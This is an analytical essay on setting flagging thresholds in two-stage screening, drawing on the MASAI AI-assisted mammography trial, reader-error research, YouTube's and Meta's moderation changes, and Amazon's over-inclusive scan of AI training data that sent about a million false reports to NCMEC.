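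The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines Lång and colleagues' interim report with the final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The number of cancers found in the whole trial comes from Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*, and the number of interval cancers comes from the university's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

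| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,020 women analysed** | | |
| Call-backs | 861 | 817 |
| Call-backs that found no cancer | 617 | 614 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **All 105,915 women analysed** | | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Over the whole trial, they found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms (call-backs of women without cancer). Lowering a threshold usually adds more false alarms for each extra case found, as it did for SkillScreen's last points of recall.

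The extra cancers can't have come from the triage alone, since it only removed readers. The AI also helped the radiologists who remained. They saw every score, and for images scoring 8 or more they saw marks on suspicious areas. They were also instructed to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. This rule lowers the threshold for a call-back, but only where cancer is most likely. MASAI tested all of this as one package, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributed.

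The result for interval cancers is less decisive than 82 against 93 suggests. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit a modest rise as well as a large fall. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse. Under its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher would still have been a success, because the method reduced the amount of reading. Based on the comparison group's figures, that would mean about 19 more interval cancers in exchange for roughly 49,000 fewer readings. The trial put the trade-off it would accept in writing before it started, which few screening projects do.

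Studies of other programmes also show that using AI to reassign readers has different effects from using it to add flags. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, triage left cancer detection about the same and cut call-backs by 11%. When AI instead replaced one of the two readers, the change in call-backs ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, with the big rises in studies where a flag from either the AI or the human was enough. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found the same pattern within one programme. Adding an AI reading to the usual ones found more cancers but raised call-backs by 11.3% and workload by 6%, while a simulated triage scheme cut workload by 44% and call-backs by 5.8% but led to one missed cancer.

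In MASAI, a radiologist still read the images that the AI scored low and could overrule the score, so the AI's misses could still be caught. Some proposals would cut human reading further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that estimates a 70% cut in reading, with 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed. Compared with two readings per image, a 70% cut leaves an average of 0.6, so at least four in ten images would have no human reader, which is much closer to how a misuse filter works.

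### Overdiagnosis: an error that a biopsy confirms

Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can only do harm. More testing doesn't correct overdiagnosis, because a biopsy shows whether the cells are cancerous, and in these women they are. The case is then counted as a success. A second stage can correct only the errors that its test can detect. Likewise, a moderator who checks whether a message breaks a rule will confirm a flag on someone who broke the rule but was never going to hurt anybody.

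MASAI's totals are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers. If the AI had only helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by about as much as screen-detected cancers rose. But the AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers and only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 cancers against 355. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

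Many of the 65 surplus cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have caught, in which case the women were diagnosed a year or two earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosed cancers raise the trial's recall, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would cut the AI group's recall from 80.5% to 76.9%, reducing its lead over the control group's 73.8% by about half.

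Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lund University reports that a large proportion of these were of the more severe type. A July 2026 expert paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Their being invasive is some reassurance, but overdiagnosed cancers would also be small and not have spread to the lymph nodes. A better test would be whether the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers in later rounds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

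### What a corrected false alarm costs

The advice to flag too much treats false alarms as minor errors because experts correct them. In MASAI's interim results, there were about 2.5 false alarms for each cancer found with AI and about 3 without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% per visit, but the risk adds up because Sweden invites women about 20 times between the ages of 40 and 74. If every visit carried the same independent risk, about a quarter of women who attended them all would have at least one false alarm. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since some women's mammograms are harder to read and the same women may get several false alarms.

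*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms. By the time experts correct a false flag, the woman has already been through the wait and the extra imaging, and perhaps a biopsy. The experience could also deter her from later screenings, so a false flag in one round could lead to a missed cancer in another. A trial that follows only one round of screening wouldn't count that missed cancer as a harm of the false flag.

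In the two-stage formula, these harms belong in c, the cost of a review. A programme that entered only the radiologist's time would get too low a threshold. The harms also explain why European programmes have readers discuss a case before calling the woman back, since another look at the image does her no harm and a call-back does a good deal.

### Readers miss more when cancers are rare

The formula also includes r, the share of true cases that the reviewer catches. We have mostly treated r as fixed so far, but human readers catch a smaller share when true cases are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in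 a hundred did. Several later experiments have replicated the result.

Those were volunteers, and radiologists might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working American hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in routine work. In the session, where half the images showed cancer, the six missed an average of 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the session.

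The radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient depended on it, so prevalence was not the only difference between the conditions. But if that knowledge changed their effort, they would probably have tried harder with patients who seemed real. Fatigue isn't an obvious explanation either, because they did better in a three-hour session made up entirely of test cases.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw the same shift in Sweden. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had called back 61% of the women with cancer in the study sample and 2% of the healthy women. Three other radiologists read the same images as a list in which half showed cancer, and they would have called back 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. Nobody had told these three what share of the images showed cancer, but the researchers think they gradually noticed it was high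 and became more willing to flag. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the second group were different readers and didn't have the women's earlier images.

At the discussion stage, reviewers cleared 11 of the 17 healthy women flagged in ordinary screening, but only two of the 126 flagged from a list where half the cases were cancers. Reviewers are poor at clearing false flags when they expect to find cancer and poor at catching cancers when they don't.

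It is partly sensible for readers to want stronger evidence when cancer is rarer, because an ambiguous shadow is then more likely to be harmless. Evans and colleagues call the habit "probably adaptive" in most of life. But it does harm when a miss is so serious that the reviewer should act on even a small chance of a real case, which is also the usual reason for flagging generously.

Telling people to look more carefully doesn't seem to help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in the laboratory, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture the searcher had not looked at. Another failed remedy closely resembles two-stage screening. Researchers asked people to pick the item most like the target in every picture, and then to decide whether it was the target.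 The low-prevalence effect had disappeared in an earlier experiment where people only had to pick, but it returned when they had to make the second decision.

### Readers follow the machine

Reviewers in a two-stage system also know the machine's verdict, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when one's own evidence points the other way. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they took to be an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, inexperienced readers chose it 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. Sánchez also reports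 that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

An experiment with planted errors shows that people can be misled, but not how often this happens with a real system. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested a real one by having the three radiologists reread the 758 images six weeks later with the AI's score and marks. The share of healthy women called back fell from 33% to 14%, but the share of cancers caught also fell, from 81% to 75%. The readers missed 39 cancers they had caught without AI and caught 16 they had missed. Across the two reading positions, they switched from flagging to clearing 168 times, wrongly in 57 cases, and from clearing to flagging only six times.

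The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its advice pulled the readers back towards the mix of errors found there. In a real clinic, where nearly all the women are healthy, most of those switches would have been right. But the reason for having a second stage is that its mistakes are independent of the first's. Reviewers who see the first stage's score may repeat its mistakes, by clearing a true case that scored low or confirming a false one that was confidently flagged.

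Long use of AI may also wear down the skill reviewers need to disagree with it. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. This is a single study and it wasn't randomised, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop.

Many false alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing a lot of wrong ones. The evidence for this in mammography is indirect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection software of the early 2000s put many false marks on images, and that a large study in ordinary practice found it failed to improve accuracy and made some measures worse. That fits alert fatigue but doesn't prove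 it, because the software may simply have been bad. MASAI's designers took the risk seriously enough to hide the AI's marks on the 70% of images with the lowest scores, partly to avoid disturbing the readers.

### How a lower threshold can lower the reviewer's recall

When an operator lowers the first-stage threshold, the queue gets longer and true cases make up a smaller share of it. Each true case is then more likely to reach a reviewer, but the reviewer is less likely to recognise it. Suppose there are 100 true cases, and reviewers miss the same share as the volunteers in the original laboratory experiment did.

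| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 80 | 96 |
| Items in the queue | 800 | 9,600 |
| Share of the queue that is real | 10% | 1% |
| Reviewer's recall | 84% | 70% |
| True cases caught | 67 | 67 |

The looser threshold flags 16 more true cases at the first stage, but reviewers then have to read 12 times as many items and miss enough additional true cases to cancel that gain. In general, lowering the threshold helps only if it raises the first stage's recall by a larger proportion than it lowers the reviewers'.

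The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen, and people reading messages may not behave like people searching pictures. But harmful requests were even rarer in the review queue from the earlier example of a million requests, at about one in 520. An operator can't assume that reviewers who did well on a test set full of harmful requests will do as well on a queue like that.

MASAI did roughly the opposite. It gave the second reader a list in which perhaps one woman in 20 had cancer, instead of one in 200, and the evidence above suggests that this alone should make the reader more alert. The images with a single reader contained a smaller share of cancers than in ordinary screening, and readers may have missed a larger share of them. If so, the loss was too small to show up as a rise in interval cancers.

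Operators can also make true cases seem more common by adding known ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that was present in a tenth of the displays. They found it more often when the experimenters added 50 displays and showed them the answer after each one. For about half the students, the added displays were scattered through the task and all contained the letter. For the others, they came in a single block and half contained it. Both methods worked, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the added displays helped by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mostly to train and monitor staff.

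The method is less proven in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve recall over having two people screen each image. Planted cases would still be useful for measurement, as Evans and colleagues suggest, because whoever planted them knows the right answers and can count how many the reviewers miss at the prevalence they face in practice.

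## YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025: what happened when platforms moved the threshold

Breast screening programmes kept their human readers when they added AI, but YouTube lost much of its human review to the pandemic in spring 2020. The company chose to remove too many videos rather than too few. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did the opposite in January 2025, requiring more confidence before removing a post. Both companies published figures on the results, so the two episodes are rough field tests of how changing the threshold affects each kind of error.

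### YouTube without its second stage

YouTube normally screens in two stages: software flags videos that may break the rules, and trained reviewers judge most of them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that the software acts alone only when its confidence is very high, for example on spam or copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. YouTube removed about six million videos in the first quarter of 2020, so if reviewers cleared even two million, about a quarter of the software's flags would have been wrong.

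In March 2020 YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of them might not break any rule. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, published the same month, helps explain the warning. Google had deliberately configured these systems to find content that "may violate" its policies. That setting is sensible when a reviewer checks the flags, but YouTube was now going to remove some videos without that check.

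YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos by itself. The alternative it saw was to cut flagging back to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. The formulas for one- and two-stage screening suggest a mixture of the two. A platform that loses its reviewers minimizes the expected harm from errors if it takes the videos it would have sent them, removes those above Elkan's one-stage threshold, and leaves the rest up.

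YouTube considered misses worse in some categories than in others. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and says that removals in those categories more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports about 260,000 removals for violent extremism in the first quarter and 921,000 in the second. The child-safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

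YouTube also reduced the harm from each mistake. Its usual penalty for a second violation is a strike, which stops a channel from posting for a week, and it terminates channels that get three strikes within 90 days. When it removed videos without human review, YouTube issued no strikes unless it was very confident of a violation. Most uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed therefore lost a video but kept their channel in good standing. The spam filter that returned messages instead of deleting them similarly reduced the harm from false flags.

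Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the counts from YouTube's enforcement report, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
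| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the appeals that YouTube would have received anyway succeeded at the old rate, about three in four of the extra appeals succeeded. This rate is the relevant one for setting a threshold because it concerns the videos that the change added to the removals.

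In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing more reviewers back (Tubefilter, 2020). According to the newspaper's article, reposted by Low (2020), the reason was that human reviewers make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, where a video's meaning often depends on its context. YouTube had already said in August that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact.

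### Whether viewers saw less harmful video

YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, by sampling views and having reviewers check the videos. In Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate was 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.18–0.21% in the second. The rate did not visibly fall, even though removals nearly doubled.

The extra removals may still have done some good. Without them, the rate might have risen because fewer reviewers were working, but there was no comparison group to test this. People were also uploading and watching different things during lockdown. The rate was also measured less reliably, because fewer reviewers were available to label the samples. Google warns that the data for the last two weeks of March and the first two of April may not be representative.

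The measure also leaves out spam and gives no weight to videos nobody watches. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, 65% of the videos removed in the last quarter of 2019 had no views. Doubling removals could therefore have had little effect on what people saw, especially if the software already caught the most watched violations.

In the third quarter, as reviewers were returning, the rate fell to 0.15–0.17%. We would expect this if reviewers catch things that software misses, but a change in a single quarter could have other causes. All these figures come from the company, and Google commissioned and funded the outside assessment of the method, Barnett's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021).

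### Why appeals don't give the error rate

In an appeal system, the second stage comes after the platform has removed the video, and a person reviews it only if the uploader objects. On YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles the appeal.

The 2020 figures don't establish how often YouTube removed videos wrongly. Uploaders appealed about 3% of removals, and about half of those appeals succeeded, but the contested removals are unlikely to resemble the other 97%. Spammers who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, so the success rate among appeals probably overstates the error rate. However, plenty of people whose videos were harmless won't have appealed either, particularly if nobody was watching them.

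If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. The appeals data can't be used to count wrongful removals that uploaders didn't appeal, or appealed and lost.

| Share of wrongly removed videos whose uploaders appealed and won | Wrongly removed videos | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
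| 25% | 644,000 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 14% |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 28% |

The share of people who appeal also changes over time. In a later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.5 million removals, 482,000 appeals and 72,000 reinstatements. YouTube removed fewer videos than in spring 2020 but received about 50% more appeals, and only 15% of them succeeded. The software would therefore seem worse if judged by the number of appeals, but much better if judged by their success rate. The percentages are approximate because uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so a reinstatement may belong to a removal from the previous quarter.

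Reviewers could have estimated the share of wrongful removals to within about three percentage points by rechecking a random sample of 1,000 of the 11.4 million removed videos. Auditing what a filter let pass is far harder because errors are much rarer there.

### What a late reinstatement does not restore

A reinstated video may have missed its audience. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* points out that a harmful video can draw thousands of views in its first few hours. Harmless videos can too, so an uploader who wins an appeal a week later may have lost most of the viewers the video would ever have had. Commentary on the day's news, for example, is out of date by then, and viewers who wanted it have found something else.

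Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) points out that creators who live off the platform can also lose income when they lose viewers. A creator whose video was wrongly removed may avoid the subject in future. Reversing a mistaken strike also doesn't make up for a week in which the channel couldn't post. In March 2020 YouTube warned that appeals would take longer than usual, just as it was about to make more mistakes, though it later assigned extra staff to appeals.

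The cost formula can include appeals. If a wrongly blocked user appeals and wins with probability a, and reinstatement repairs a share k of the harm, the average cost of a wrongful block falls from B to B(1 − ak). If one such user in ten appeals and wins, and reinstatement repairs half the harm, appeals reduce the average cost by only 5%. The good reviewer from the earlier examples wrongly confirms one harmless flag in 20, so reviewing flags before blocking anyone reduces the average cost by 95%, not counting the cost of the review and the delay.

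Appeals save reviewers' time because users pick out the decisions to recheck. YouTube's staff had 325,000 appeals to consider instead of 11.4 million removals, and half of those appeals were justified. With errors that common in the queue, reviewers should also be less prone to the low-prevalence effect. Appeals are therefore worth having, but a platform that sets a low threshold because users can appeal is relying on a correction that reaches few of the people harmed by its mistakes.

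### Meta asks for more confidence

On 7 January 2025, Meta said that using automated systems to look for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta planned to focus automated scanning on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

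Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

Meta did more than raise the threshold. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It kept automatically hiding some less severe material, such as bullying, from teenagers. On the same day, it loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so some posts that would have violated them in December were allowed in January.

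Removals fell sharply. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying and harassment, compared with 7.9 million. Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of that quarter. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

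A company that removes half as much content with the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes, so a fall in the number of mistakes doesn't show that the error rate fell. Precision is a better guide, and Meta began publishing it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in mid-2026.

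These figures are more useful than appeals data because Meta samples removed content and has people label it again, according to its *Precision* (2025). Meta acknowledges that the labellers sometimes err and that the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. The first published figure comes from well after the change, so the only baseline is the rough estimate for December 2024. Compared with that estimate, mistakes fell from one or two in every ten removals to about one in ten.

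That would still leave many mistakes. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful flags on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. These figures can both be true because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, but the one-in-ten error rate among removals is more useful for deciding whether to trust a removal.

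Automated removal can also go wrong suddenly. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If the filter had only escalated content to reviewers, such a bug would have filled their queue instead.

### What happened to harmful content on Meta's platforms

Meta measures misses by prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It reports that prevalence was mostly stable after January 2025. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in March.

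| | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased again | Changes it made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
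| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the whole rise can't be attributed to the higher threshold. Meta changed how it labelled samples in the third quarter of 2025, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable, and it said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. The clearest evidence that the threshold contributed is for the second quarter of 2025, when Meta itself said that its effort to reduce mistakes had let more violent content through, an explanation it had little reason to invent. The figure also fell after Meta adjusted its detection systems in the fourth quarter, which suggests that the settings matter.

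Harmful content in other categories could have increased even though its reported prevalence looked stable. Meta reported its early gains in accuracy for the United States, but its prevalence figures cover the world, and 95% of its users live elsewhere. If Americans account for about 5% of views, a doubling of some kind of harmful content in the United States would raise a global figure of 0.065% only to about 0.068%. Meta also judges its samples for hateful conduct by its current rules, so a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss, however many people see it.

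A better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that it used to close gaps in enforcement, and its overall precision stayed at about nine in ten. It has also used these models to take posts that are very likely harmless out of the review queue, which gives reviewers more time for posts that probably break the rules.

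### The Oversight Board's objections

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, responded in April 2025 with *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to find out whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those at war or in crisis. A global average can't show these differences, because a serious rise in harm in one small country would barely change it.

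The Board's own cases include both kinds of error. Meta wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a word that its rules allow performers to use about themselves, and the Board noted that such removals can damage people's livelihoods. Meta also left up three posts that supported violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024. It labelled the country a high-risk location on 6 August, after all three had appeared. The Board ordered Meta to take the posts down, but the riots were long over by then, so the removal was less useful, just as a reinstatement is when it comes late.

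Some critics of Meta's new rules still supported fewer automated removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But EFF objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, in ways that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Meta replied to the Board in June. In its response, which it added to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), the company says it assessed the risks before January and took account of safeguards such as its other policies and user reports. The Board had asked Meta to study and limit the harm to LGBTQ+ people and to report back every six months. Meta promised only to assess whether it could do this.

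User reports help catch harmful posts that filters miss on a public platform, though they come only after someone has seen the post and sometimes depend on the victim to complain. They let Meta correct some misses, so it can reasonably set a higher threshold than it could without them. A misuse filter on a private chat with an AI system doesn't have this backup, because the only person who sees what it missed is usually the one who asked for it.

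## Amazon's scan of AI training data: a million reports sent before human review

YouTube and Meta dealt with most of their own false flags because their staff heard the appeals, but in 2025 Amazon passed its false flags to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). This American nonprofit collects reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and makes them available to police. Amazon was gathering images and videos from the public web to train AI models, and it scanned them for known CSAM. It removed everything the scan flagged and reported each item to NCMEC.

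In a letter of 22 April to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 items in 2025. Human reviewers then confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%, or about 250 false reports for each true one.

The scan compared hashes, which are short codes that identify files. Two files with the same exact hash are almost certainly identical, but an exact comparison misses cropped or compressed copies. Looser methods also accept near matches, and the operator decides how close a match must be. In a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that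 this produced a high percentage of false positives.

Even so, the scan flagged only a tiny share of harmless items. Amazon said in its transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the scan flagged about one in every 1,800 harmless items.

Amazon hasn't published how close each match was, so outsiders can't tell what the loose threshold gained. If most of the 4,376 confirmed items were exact copies, a strict threshold would have found them with hardly any false flags.

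### Two actions and one threshold

Amazon removed each flagged item from its training data and reported it to NCMEC. If an image was harmless, removing it left the model with one fewer image out of billions, but reporting it gave NCMEC and the police a false report of a serious crime.

The table applies Elkan's single-stage rule to each action. The cost ratios are assumptions, chosen only to show how far apart the thresholds can be.

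| | Remove from training data | Report to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the item is innocent | The model trains on one item fewer | NCMEC and police receive a false report |
| Harm of not acting on real CSAM | The model trains on it | The image may stay online and an offender may go undetected |
| Assumed ratio of the second harm to the first | 1,000 | 10 |
| Act if the chance of CSAM is above | 0.1% | 9.1% |

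On average, an item Amazon flagged had a 0.4% chance of being CSAM, which is enough to justify removal under these assumptions. Items that barely matched were presumably less likely than average to be CSAM, so the threshold may have been too low even for removal, but that mistake would have done little harm.

A 0.4% chance that a file is CSAM justifies an unreviewed report only if failing to report real CSAM is at least 250 times as bad as sending a false report. Many people would accept that ratio for a report that could lead police to a child in danger. But none of Amazon's reports contained enough information to do that, so failing to send one would have done little harm.

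Amazon could have kept its low threshold for removal and had people check the removed items before reporting any. At ten seconds an item, checking the whole year's flags would have taken about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. That is about 42 minutes of review for each confirmed item. The work can also be distressing, though more than 99% of these items turned out not to be CSAM. Amazon eventually had people review the items anyway, so reviewing them first would probably have added little work.

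Amazon has since adopted this order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises an August 2026 update from NCMEC that Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them. Amazon also told Grassley that it had added filters that substantially reduce false positives. It did not say whether those filters also affect what it removes from its training data. If they do, Amazon may now be training its models on some borderline items it would have thrown out in 2025, which would be a poor trade.

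### Reports that NCMEC could not check

NCMEC is a second stage that receives far more material than its staff can review. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files, and software recognises a labelled file when another company sends it, so staff can concentrate on new images. Coffren (2025), who runs the Exploited Children Division, told the Senate that NCMEC's systems alerted staff to more than 1,400 reports a day in which a child seemed at imminent risk. In 2025 NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports to police as urgent, or roughly 145 a day.

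This process depends on what a report contains. Amazon's reports included neither the suspect file nor its hash, according to NCMEC's description, which Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn published in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC's analysts therefore had nothing to examine and could not have discovered that almost all of the reports were false. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

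The reports also did not identify a location or suspect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises a letter in which NCMEC said that police could not act on any of them. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the associated user.

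In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defends itself by saying it told NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this source would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties. It set up a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others, which was sensible and probably spared NCMEC a good deal of work. But Amazon's claim that it lacked the necessary data looks weaker now, because by April 2026 it had found web addresses for confirmed items, where available, and given them to NCMEC.

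Those addresses matter because NCMEC can ask a website to take an image down. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and the images or videos came down after 2.6 days on average. For Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items, NCMEC could not start this process until Amazon told it which reports were real and where the images were. Amazon had set its threshold to avoid missing abuse material, but the real finds stayed mixed in with a million false ones for months.

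Nobody has published how many hours NCMEC spent on Amazon's reports, but the total may be modest because an empty report takes little time to read. False reports with files attached probably slow the queue more. According to the committee's summary, TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, mixed with occasional real cases, which caused "major workflow issues" for NCMEC and the police. Analysts can't ignore such reports, because some of them are real.

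### How the reports distorted the figures on AI

The false reports also misled people who never handled them. NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for several reasons, such as a user generating an abuse image or a scan finding an old photograph in training data. Amazon's reports were of the second kind, and the company says none of them involved AI-generated material.

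In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet", in the words of its headline, and that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon, so at least 78% involved no AI-generated images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper ran a correction a day later, which said only that the total included attempts to make such images.

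The misunderstanding reached Congress, where a press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. On 2 March 2026, a month after Bloomberg explained where the reports came from, Grassley (2026) used a count of 440,419 reports from the same six months to support a statement that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing".

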